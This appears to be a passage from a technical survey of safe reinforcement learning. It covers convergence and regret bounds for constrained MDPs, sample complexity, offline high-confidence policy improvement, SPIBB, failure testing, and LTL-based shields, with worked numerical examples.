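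Lu and colleagues prove a rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ for the original problem with a method that solves each priced problem accurately, without requiring the starting distribution to cover every state. They then replace the accurate solution with a single policy update, which turns dual descent back into a simple primal-dual loop. The best policy changes with the price, but if the price moves slowly, one update from the previous policy is enough to stay close to the best one, and they prove a rate of $1/\epsilon^5$.

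An accurate starting policy improves this to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, and $K$ policy updates per price change give $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$. The improvement relies on errors that shrink quadratically once they are small. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1$, the recursion in the proof is

$$L_{t+1} \le 99\,\big(\text{drift}_t + L_t\big)^2,$$

where $L_t$ is the largest error in any log-probability and the drift comes from the change of price. It shrinks errors only if they start below about 0.01, so the first policy must match its target to within about 1% in every action probability.

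The table compares the growth rates at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are not estimates of training time.

| Method | Policy that the theorem covers | Growth in updates | At $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Average over training | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 |
| RPG-PD | Last policy | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 1,000,000 |
| Müller and colleagues | Last policy, fixed-length episodes | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | 10,000,000,000 |
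| Lu and colleagues, one update per price | Final policy | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 100,000 |
| The same, with an accurate start | Final policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | about 3,200 |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate inner solution | Final policy | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 |

After the last price update, the method of Lu and colleagues solves the priced problem once more from the initial policy and returns the result. This extra step adds little computation, and the theorem covers only the recomputed policy, not the last one from the loop. In their test on a two-armed version of the one-state problem, NPG-PD kept oscillating, while a single-update version of their method converged to zero loss and zero violation.

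None of these theorems guarantees that the policies stay within their limits during training. If the multiplier starts at zero, violations initially carry no penalty, and the policy keeps violating the limit until the multiplier has risen far enough. This fits the obstacle experiments by Mestres and colleagues, in which the primal-dual method violated its limit far more often when the multiplier started at 0 than at 4.

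### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

The same scheme applies to fine-tuning a language model for helpfulness under a limit on harmful output. One scoring model supplies a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and another supplies a cost $c(x,y)$. Fine-tuning usually also penalizes the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, with some weight $\beta$. At a fixed price, the best distribution over whole responses is

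$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Like the entropy term above, the KL penalty makes the solution unique and lets it vary smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier. Because the objective is concave in the distribution over responses and the expected cost is linear, Slater's condition again gives a zero duality gap. This proof applies to unrestricted distributions. A network trained by gradient steps may not come close to the formula, so only measurements on the trained model can show how well it keeps to the limit. Even a model that matches the formula is only guaranteed to keep the average cost within the limit. With costs of 0 or 1 and a limit of 0.01, it could always respond harmfully to 1% of prompts and harmlessly to the rest. The theorem also takes the cost scores as given, so it does not cover harmful responses that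 the scoring model rates as safe.

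## Guarantees from a finite amount of data

Most convergence theorems for constraints enforced with Lagrange multipliers assume that the algorithm can calculate each policy's return and cost exactly. In practice, it must estimate them from a limited number of episodes, and an unlucky sample can make the estimates inaccurate. A guarantee for a learned policy therefore holds only with a stated confidence and with enough data.

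Hoeffding's inequality shows how confidence and data are related. Suppose that $n$ independent observations of a cost between 0 and 1 have average $\hat c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean is at most

$$\hat c + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the added term is about 0.12 after 100 observations and 0.012 after 10,000. Making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data, and nearly all the bounds below scale the same way.

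### Regret and cumulative violation

When an agent learns by interaction, it affects the world with each policy it tries. Regret measures the return it gives up along the way. Over $K$ episodes, it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J^* - J(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $J^*$ is the best return of any feasible policy. If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. Cumulative violation is the matching sum for cost, either signed or counting only the excesses. Regret allows cancellation too, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than $J^*$ and offset the losses of other policies.

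Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for unknown CMDPs with finitely many states. They bounded the sums of positive parts, for both return and cost, for the two algorithms that use linear programming, but only the signed sums for the two that use Lagrange multipliers. All four bounds grow like $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes can lead to ten times as much total violation.

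### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

OptCMDP, one of the linear programming methods, keeps a confidence set of all models statistically compatible with the data so far. Before each episode, it searches for the combination of a policy and a model from this set that gives the best return within the cost limit. This optimism encourages exploration because the agent tries actions that might give a high return, and the results either confirm the high return or rule out the models that predicted it. But the search is also optimistic about cost, so an untried action can look harmless.

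Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, stay optimistic about reward but assume that costs are as high as the data plausibly allow. Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode. Action 0 has no reward and no cost. Action 1 has reward 1 and an unknown average cost, which is really 0.4, and the limit is 0.3. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.75. Before it has any data, the agent must allow for a cost of 1, so it can take action 1 with probability at most 0.3. After 100 tries with an average cost of 0.4, the 95% upper bound is 0.52 and the permitted probability rises to 0.57. After 10,000 tries it is 0.73. (A bound that has to hold in every episode at once must be somewhat wider.)

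Their algorithm for larger problems, OptPess-LP, requires a policy already known to be strictly within the limit. It runs this baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it chooses the policy with the best optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. As data accumulate, the pessimistic costs fall and more policies become available. With high probability, every policy it runs is feasible, and its regret still grows only like $\sqrt K$.

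The baseline phase can be extremely long. With the published constants, an agent facing 10 states, two actions and 10 steps per episode stays on its baseline for about 139 million episodes, if the baseline is one unit below the limit and the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence over a billion episodes. This is a favourable case because the baseline always follows the same path. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) saw the same problem in the simulations in *DOPE*, where OptPess-LP chose the baseline for long stretches and learned very slowly.

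DOPE also starts with the baseline, but then it searches over the transition probabilities in its confidence set as well as over policies. Its proof of safety has three steps:

1. With high probability, the confidence sets contain the true model in every episode.
2. The algorithm adds a penalty to the cost of each state-action pair. Summed over an episode, the penalties are at least as large as the error in expected cost from using the wrong transition probabilities.
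3. So if a policy's penalized cost in the chosen model is within the limit, its true expected cost is too.

The first step covers all $K$ episodes together, so there is no need to add up a separate chance of error for each update.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a three-state problem and on a simulated media stream that could use a fast connection for only half the time on average. In 20 runs of each, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint, while OptCMDP violated it heavily. DOPE had much lower regret than OptPess-LP. However, the baseline policies were optimal for a limit one-fifth as high, and calculating them requires the true model, which a real user would not have.

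Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found a small gap in DOPE's proof. The proof assumes that the penalties never rise as data arrive, but the published formula allows them to. A slightly larger penalty fixes this. Their algorithm, DOPE+, has a better regret bound for long episodes, but one term in its penalty contains the factor $10^4H^2S^2$. With 10 states and 10 steps per episode, that term exceeds the highest possible cost of a step until the agent has visited a state-action pair at that step more than 100 million times.

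The table lists the main bounds without constants and logarithms. $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. $m$ is the known baseline's margin below the limit, and $\xi$ is the largest margin that any policy can achieve.

| Algorithm | Known in advance | Total violation | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Nothing, but a feasible policy must exist | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
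| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Constant, after cancellation | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/m$ |
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/m$ |
| DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/m$ |
| DOPE+ | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/m$ |
| MA-OPS | A strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost | Zero | $\sqrt K/\xi + 1/(m\xi)$, other factors omitted |

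Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for users who know that a strictly safe policy with a certain cost exists but don't know which policy it is. In its row, $m$ is the margin of that unknown policy. The algorithm tightens the limit at first and relaxes it later, so slack eventually offsets early violations. Even without logarithms, the constant for the same 10-state problem is on the order of 200 million units of cost, enough to break the limit by the maximum amount for 20 million episodes.

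The last row comes from *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026). A baseline barely within its limit leaves little room for exploration, which is why the other zero-violation bounds contain $1/m$. MA-OPS first uses that room to look for a policy with a larger margin, then makes that policy its new baseline. With $m = 0.01$, $\xi = 1$ and a million episodes, the factor $\sqrt K/m$ is 100,000, while $\sqrt K/\xi + 1/(m\xi)$ is 1,100. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve this dependence on $K$, $m$ and $\xi$ by more than logarithmic factors.

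MA-OPS explores by randomly choosing either the baseline or a new policy before each episode and following it to the end. If $w$ is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost, $\beta$ an upper bound on the baseline's cost and $d$ the limit, it picks the baseline with probability $(w-d)/(w-\beta)$. The average cost is then at most $d$. But the new policy may be well over the limit on its own, so "feasible in every episode" holds only for the average over the random choice.

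These algorithms store a count for each state-action pair at each step, which is impossible in large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to problems with a known linear structure. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns the structure, with bounds that don't depend on the number of states. But the algorithm's regret and violation can both grow like $K^{3/4}$, and the best possible rate is unknown.

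All of these limits apply to the total cost of an episode, so a high cost at one step can be offset by low costs at others. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by limiting the expected cost at each step. It allows some violation during exploration and bounds the total violation.

### Why strict feasibility takes more data

A user may care only about the policy that comes out at the end. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study this case for an agent with a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may lose up to $\epsilon$ of return and exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may lose the same amount of return but may not exceed the limit at all. Ignoring logarithms and constants,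 the numbers of samples needed are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\xi^2}.$$

The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for unconstrained problems. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid needing the extra data.

A small example shows why the margin $\xi$ matters. Suppose the cost limit is 0.5, a bold action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and a cautious action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.49. The best policy always takes the bold action. If the agent overestimates the bold action's cost as 0.51, it can take that action only half the time to stay within the limit, and it loses half the return. If the cautious action had a cost of 0, the agent could make the same error and still take the bold action 98% of the time,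 losing only 2% of the return. The safest policy's margin is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The algorithm guards against estimation error by tightening the cost limit by $\Delta$. This lowers the best achievable return by at most the Lagrange multiplier times $\Delta$, and the multiplier is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. To lose no more than $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs $\Delta$ to be about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\xi$, and it has to estimate costs to that accuracy. Relaxed feasibility needs an accuracy of only $\epsilon$. Squaring the ratio of the two accuracies gives the extra factor $1/((1-\gamma)^2\xi^2)$.

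With 10 states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\xi = 1$, the formulas give 20 million samples for relaxed feasibility and 200 billion for strict feasibility. A margin of $\xi = 10$ would reduce the figure for strict feasibility to 2 billion. Users who can accept a larger loss of return can tighten the limit further and need far less data.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) achieves comparable rates without such a simulator. The agent learns from ordinary episodes of $H$ steps and needs about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$ for strict feasibility. The strict guarantee covers only the policy returned after learning, whereas the guarantees for OptPess-LP and DOPE also cover the episodes used for learning.

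The margin also matters for the long-run average reward, where *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a bound with the same factor $1/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$. With several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin as the largest slack that a single policy can leave under all the limits at once, so one very tight limit is enough to make the whole problem require many samples.

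### Testing a policy on recorded data

Hospitals and companies often have records of past decisions but cannot let an agent experiment. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed an algorithm for this situation. The user chooses a minimum return and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It works as follows:

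1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return with confidence $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is above the minimum. Otherwise, return no solution.

The candidate policy must be chosen without using the test set. If each of 100 bad policies has an independent 5% chance of passing the test, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will pass, and a search on the test data would find it.

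The test data come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them. Importance sampling multiplies the return of each episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but it becomes noisy when episodes are long. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new one chooses 60–40 at each of 100 steps. The average squared weight is then $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, so 10,000 episodes are about as informative as 200 from the new policy. The largest possible weight is about 80 million, which makes a simple Hoeffding bound useless. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), a companion paper by Thomas and colleagues, develops a lower confidence bound for this kind of estimate.

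To guarantee safety, an algorithm must be able to return no solution. If it always has to return a new policy, it cannot satisfy the guarantee when there is too little data or no acceptable policy exists. But an algorithm that never returns a policy satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee alone does not make an algorithm useful.

The parameter $\delta$ is also easy to misread. It limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, not the share of returned policies that are bad. If 100 hospitals run the algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$ and every candidate is bad, about five candidates will pass, and every policy the hospitals adopt will be bad.

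Each repeated use adds another chance of error. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds of improvement by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With $\delta = 0.05$, the correct bound for 10 rounds is 50% instead of 10%, and for 20 rounds it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. For 95% confidence over 20 rounds, each test needs $\delta = 0.0025$.

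Thomas and colleagues (2019) generalized the approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more functions $g_i$ that are positive when a solution behaves undesirably. If $a(D)$ is the solution that algorithm $a$ produces from data $D$, the designer must ensure that

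$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

For a cost limit, $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - d$. In ordinary machine learning, the designer writes an objective and the algorithm looks for a solution that scores well on it. Here the requirement applies to the algorithm itself, so users can rely on it even if they can't check each solution.

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1, and the average cost in test episodes that follow the candidate policy is 0.08. With 1,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound is 0.119 and the algorithm returns no solution. With 10,000 episodes and the same average, the bound is 0.092 and the candidate passes.

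### Keeping to the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that compares the new policy with the one that produced the recorded data. SPIBB copies the old policy's behaviour wherever there is too little data to justify a change.

Suppose doctors treated 1,000 patients in the same condition, 600 with drug A, 395 with drug B and 5 with drug C. All five patients on C recovered. A naive algorithm would give everyone C, even though five recoveries could be luck. If SPIBB requires at least 50 cases before it changes how often a drug is given, it keeps giving C to 0.5% of patients and divides the other 99.5% between A and B according to their estimated results.

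Laroche and colleagues prove a safe-improvement guarantee for this version. A variant that may use a rare action less often than the baseline, but never more often, did even better in their experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a limit on change that becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the algorithm has to estimate the baseline's probabilities from the records.

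The original guarantee covers only the return relative to the baseline. A cost that the return doesn't include can still rise, and the guarantee gives little assurance of safety if the baseline was already dangerous. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) therefore adds Seldonian-style safety constraints for problems with finitely many states.

### How many runs without a failure are enough

Instead of estimating a model, one can simply run the finished policy many times and count failures. Suppose its true failure probability is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be at most 5% for any policy that fails more often than that:

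$$0.9999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956.$$

So about 30,000 runs are needed, all without a failure. At 10 minutes each, they would take 208 days of continuous operation. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is three divided by the failure probability.

A test planned from the start to allow one failure requires about 47,400 runs. Testing ten policies and keeping any that pass requires about 53,000 failure-free runs for each policy, to hold the total chance of error at 5%. If the policy changes after the test, the count restarts from zero. Runs that share a fault or the same weather are not independent, so 30,000 runs on one sunny day provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent runs.

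### When the environment changes after the test

All of these results assume that the policy will run in the same environment that produced the data. If each transition distribution shifts by at most $e$ in total variation after the test, the distribution of whole runs over $H$ steps can shift by up to $He$, and so can the failure probability. With 100 steps and $e = 0.0001$, a policy certified at 1 failure in 10,000 could fail in slightly more than 1% of runs. If costs are at most 1 per step, its expected total cost could rise by up to 1. With no limit on the shift, the test provides no guarantee about the new environment.

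Continued learning does not necessarily make an agent safer. In the one-decision example, suppose the average cost of action 1 jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 after 10,000 tries. The agent still takes it with probability 0.73, so its expected cost is 0.58, nearly twice the limit. Because the agent averages old and new data, its upper bound on the cost stays below the true cost until it has tried the action more than 10 million times. By then the old data have made the confidence interval so narrow that a small remaining bias is enough to make the agent exceed the limit.

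Zuo and Stradi allow the losses that the agent tries to minimize to change arbitrarily between episodes, but the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs must stay fixed. Their regret bound therefore still holds when the objective changes, but their safety guarantee does not cover changes in what is dangerous. Such a change can also make the baseline policy unsafe, which leaves OptPess-LP, DOPE and MA-OPS with no safe policy to fall back on.

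Vaswani and colleagues' results are for a simulator, so moving to the real system is already a change of this kind. The guarantees from high-confidence policy improvement, Seldonian tests and shields built from samples hold only for the environment that produced the data. If drug A was better in the records but a new strain of the disease resists it, SPIBB's "improved" policy will do worse than the doctors it learned from, however many old cases the records contain.

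## Shields that rule out every violation in a known model

A shield sits between the learning agent and the environment and blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable. It needs a model of everything the environment might do, but with one it can rule out failure in every run, from the first step of training, whereas a test on recorded data can show, with some confidence, that a policy rarely fails. Researchers first proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

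### Rules about sequences of events

A shield enforces a rule about what may happen and in what order. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer systems, is a common language for such rules. An LTL formula combines simple facts about the current state, such as "the valve is open", using "and", "or", "not" and four operators. X means "at the next step", G means "always", F means "now or at some later step", and U means "until". A formula is true or false of an entire infinite run.

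Here are three examples:

- $\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$: a pole balanced on a cart never falls over.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal}$: a car eventually reaches its goal.
- $\mathsf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathsf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$: whenever a valve closes, it stays closed for at least three steps.

The first two come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), and the third comes from Alshiekh and colleagues.

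The pole and valve rules are safety rules. Any run that breaks one has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The rule about the car is a liveness rule, because no finite run can break it; the car might still reach the goal later. A safety rule can be more than a list of forbidden states, since whether the valve may open depends on when it last closed.

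Adding a deadline to a liveness rule turns it into a safety rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such a rule for Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A run that misses the deadline has a bad prefix, which an automaton with 31 states can detect.

### How to build a shield

The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has five steps, all of which take place before training starts:

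1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states. At each step it reads the agent's action and a label for the current situation. It remembers whatever the rule depends on and enters an error state as soon as a bad prefix occurs.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment. This second automaton lists which observations can follow which actions. It needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every relevant behaviour that the real environment can produce.
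3. Combine the two into a game, in which each state records the states of both automata. At each step the environment chooses any observation the abstraction permits, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton reaches its error state.
4. Work backwards from the losing states to find every state in which the environment could force a loss.
5. Block every action that leads to one of those states.

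For the fourth step, let $\delta(g,l,a)$ be the game state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. Let $W_0$ contain all the states in which the agent has not yet lost, and repeat

$$W_{k+1} = \{\,g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_k\,\}.$$

Each round can only remove states, so in a finite game the set eventually stops shrinking. The set that remains, $W$, is the winning region. The shield allows action $a$ exactly when $\delta(g,l,a) \in W$.

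The automaton's state plays the same role here as the accumulated cost did in the augmented states from earlier.

Consider a robot at distance $x$ from its charger, where $x$ is between 0 and 3. Its battery holds $b$ units, up to a maximum of 6. At each step it can move one position outwards, move one position back, or wait. Each step costs one unit, except that waiting at the charger refills the battery. The rule forbids an empty battery anywhere except at the charger. There are 28 combinations of $x$ and $b$, and the backward computation removes six of them:

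| Round | States removed, as $(x,b)$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | The battery is empty away from the charger |
| 1 | (2,1), (3,1) | Any action empties the battery before the robot gets back |
| 2 | (3,2) | Any action leads to a state already removed |

The computation then stops, because from every remaining state away from the charger the robot can move back one position and stay in the set. The safe states are exactly those with $b \ge x$.

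Suppose the robot is at $x = 1$ with $b = 2$. Moving outwards would take it to $x = 2$ with one unit left. That does not break the rule yet, but the charger would be two steps away with enough battery for only one, so the shield blocks the move. With $b = 3$, the same move leaves two units for the two steps back, so the shield allows it.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger example, a 100-litre water tank. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or fill up, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the valve from opening above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve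 can open again.

### Correctness, minimum interference and convergence

The first guarantee, correctness, means that if the environment behaves as the abstraction permits, every run satisfies the rule and the agent always has at least one allowed action. The proof is by induction. The run must start in $W$. From any state in $W$, whatever the environment does, some action leads back into $W$, and the shield allows only such actions. The run therefore never leaves $W$, which contains no losing states.

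This argument does not depend on how the agent learns or how good its policy is. It uses no data, so it involves no confidence level.

The second guarantee is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if the environment could respond by forcing a violation in finite time, using only behaviour that the abstraction permits. For any blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that is consistent with everything observed so far and gives positive probability to everything the abstraction permits. In this MDP, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction.

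"Minimum" here is relative to the abstraction. If the robot's abstraction recorded only whether the battery held more than three units, the shield could not distinguish three units from one, so it would block many safe moves.

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This second type also works with a finished policy that was trained without the shield. However, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

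Ordinary learning algorithms still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. With a preemptive shield, this is the original MDP with the shield's state added and the blocked actions removed. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in any finite MDP will converge to the best policy that the shield allows, provided the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's. If the battery robot knew its position but not its charge, the same move would be available on some visits to a position and not on others, and the robot could not observe why. A post-posed shield must also choose its replacement actions by a fixed rule, since otherwise the combined process would change over time.

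### Experiments and tools

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of problem in 2017. In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had a moving opponent to avoid, and the other had bombs that the robot could not stay on for more than two consecutive steps. A simulated car had to drive around a block without crashing. The other two problems were Seaquest and the water tank. They reported that the grid, car and tank shields each took at most about two seconds to compute.

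The shielded agents never broke their rules. With a correct shield and an accurate model, a violation could only have come from a programming error, so the effect on learning is more informative. Shielded agents learned faster in most of the tests, but the shield made no difference to performance in Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

One reason for the faster learning in the grid worlds is that the agent could submit a ranked list of actions and learn about each rejected action as well as the one it took. In the grid with the moving opponent, however, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the shortest route.

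The Seaquest agent learned from images of the screen, but its shield read the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors to measure both, and the guarantee would depend on the sensors' accuracy.

For years, shields were difficult to use without expertise in formal verification. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, identify the lack of software connecting shields to standard learning tools as the main obstacle. Their Python library, TempestPy, is built on Tempest, a program for computing shields, which in turn uses the model checker Storm. The user supplies three things:

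- a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems
- a safety property and the highest acceptable probability of violating it
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model

For each action in each state, TempestPy calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It allows the action if this probability is within a threshold. A threshold of zero gives the absolute shield described here, while higher thresholds allow some risk. The shield can wrap any environment that uses Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning.

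Pranger and Könighofer tested a threshold of zero on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield accounted for every move the adversary could make. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent earned little reward, and the number of times the adversary caught it kept rising. The library had generated the model automatically from the environment's definition, so the model matched the environment by construction. The experiment therefore shows that the software works but does not test what happens when the model is wrong.

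### Where the guarantee stops

The correctness proof covers only environments that fit the abstraction. In the game, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, so the shield offers no protection from that point on.

Suppose that in cold weather a step sometimes uses two units of the robot's battery instead of one. The original shield allows the robot to be at $x = 2$ with two units left, but a step back that uses both units would leave it stranded at $x = 1$.

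The designer can add cold steps to the abstraction, but this makes the shield much more restrictive. The robot must now reserve two units for every step back to the charger, so the safe states are those with $b \ge 2x$. If it leaves the charger with a full battery, it has four or five units at $x = 1$. Moving to $x = 2$ could use two more, leaving at most three, and it would need four there. The shield therefore never lets it go beyond $x = 1$, even if only one step in a million is cold.

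Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe a general weakness of classical shields in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. These shields block every action that has any chance of leading to a violation, which can mean blocking most actions. If some risk is unavoidable from the start, no such shield exists, and the designer has to accept a small probability of failure.

The size of the model is another limit. A robot on a 100-by-100 grid with 100 battery levels has a million states, and one moving obstacle on the same grid raises this to 10 billion. Complicated rules add to the problem. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that translating an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

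Leaving out irrelevant details keeps the model small. The shield for the simulated car used only the direction of any wall within 60 pixels, although the car's position and heading could vary continuously. But someone must check that this coarse description still covers everything the car can do. TempestPy lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the list with a more compact representation. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that classical shields are realistic only for known environments or simple rules, which is why they and others work on learned models.

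Even a perfect shield enforces only the rule it was given. The battery rule does not cover collisions, so the shield would let the robot run into someone as long as the robot had enough charge to get home. A formula can also fail to express what its author meant. A designer who wants the robot to keep returning to its charger might write $\mathsf{F}\,\text{charger}$, but the robot starts at the charger, so it satisfies this formula before it moves. The correct formula is $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{charger}$, which requires that at every point in the run, the robot is at the charger or will return to it later.

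### Why blocking actions does not get the job done

The battery robot can satisfy its safety rule by never leaving the charger. Suppose the designer adds the liveness rule that it must eventually deliver a parcel to $x = 3$. A shield cannot enforce this rule by blocking actions, because waiting one more step never makes the delivery impossible. The robot could therefore wait forever without any single action breaking the rule.

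With a deadline of 10 steps, the shield can force the robot to leave the charger. If the robot waits there with a full battery, the shield blocks further waiting once three steps remain, because the robot needs all three to reach $x = 3$. Each state must also include either the time remaining or the fact that the delivery is complete, which raises the number of states from 28 to as many as 336.

Without a deadline, the agent needs some other reason to make the delivery, such as a reward. If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can calculate a finite-memory policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. This becomes difficult when the agent has to learn the probabilities from experience.

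### Why most LTL objectives cannot be learned with a finite-sample guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin ask when an agent can learn to satisfy a formula with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same number must suffice for every environment of that size.

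They prove that this is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. For example, "stay upright for two steps" meets this condition, but "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

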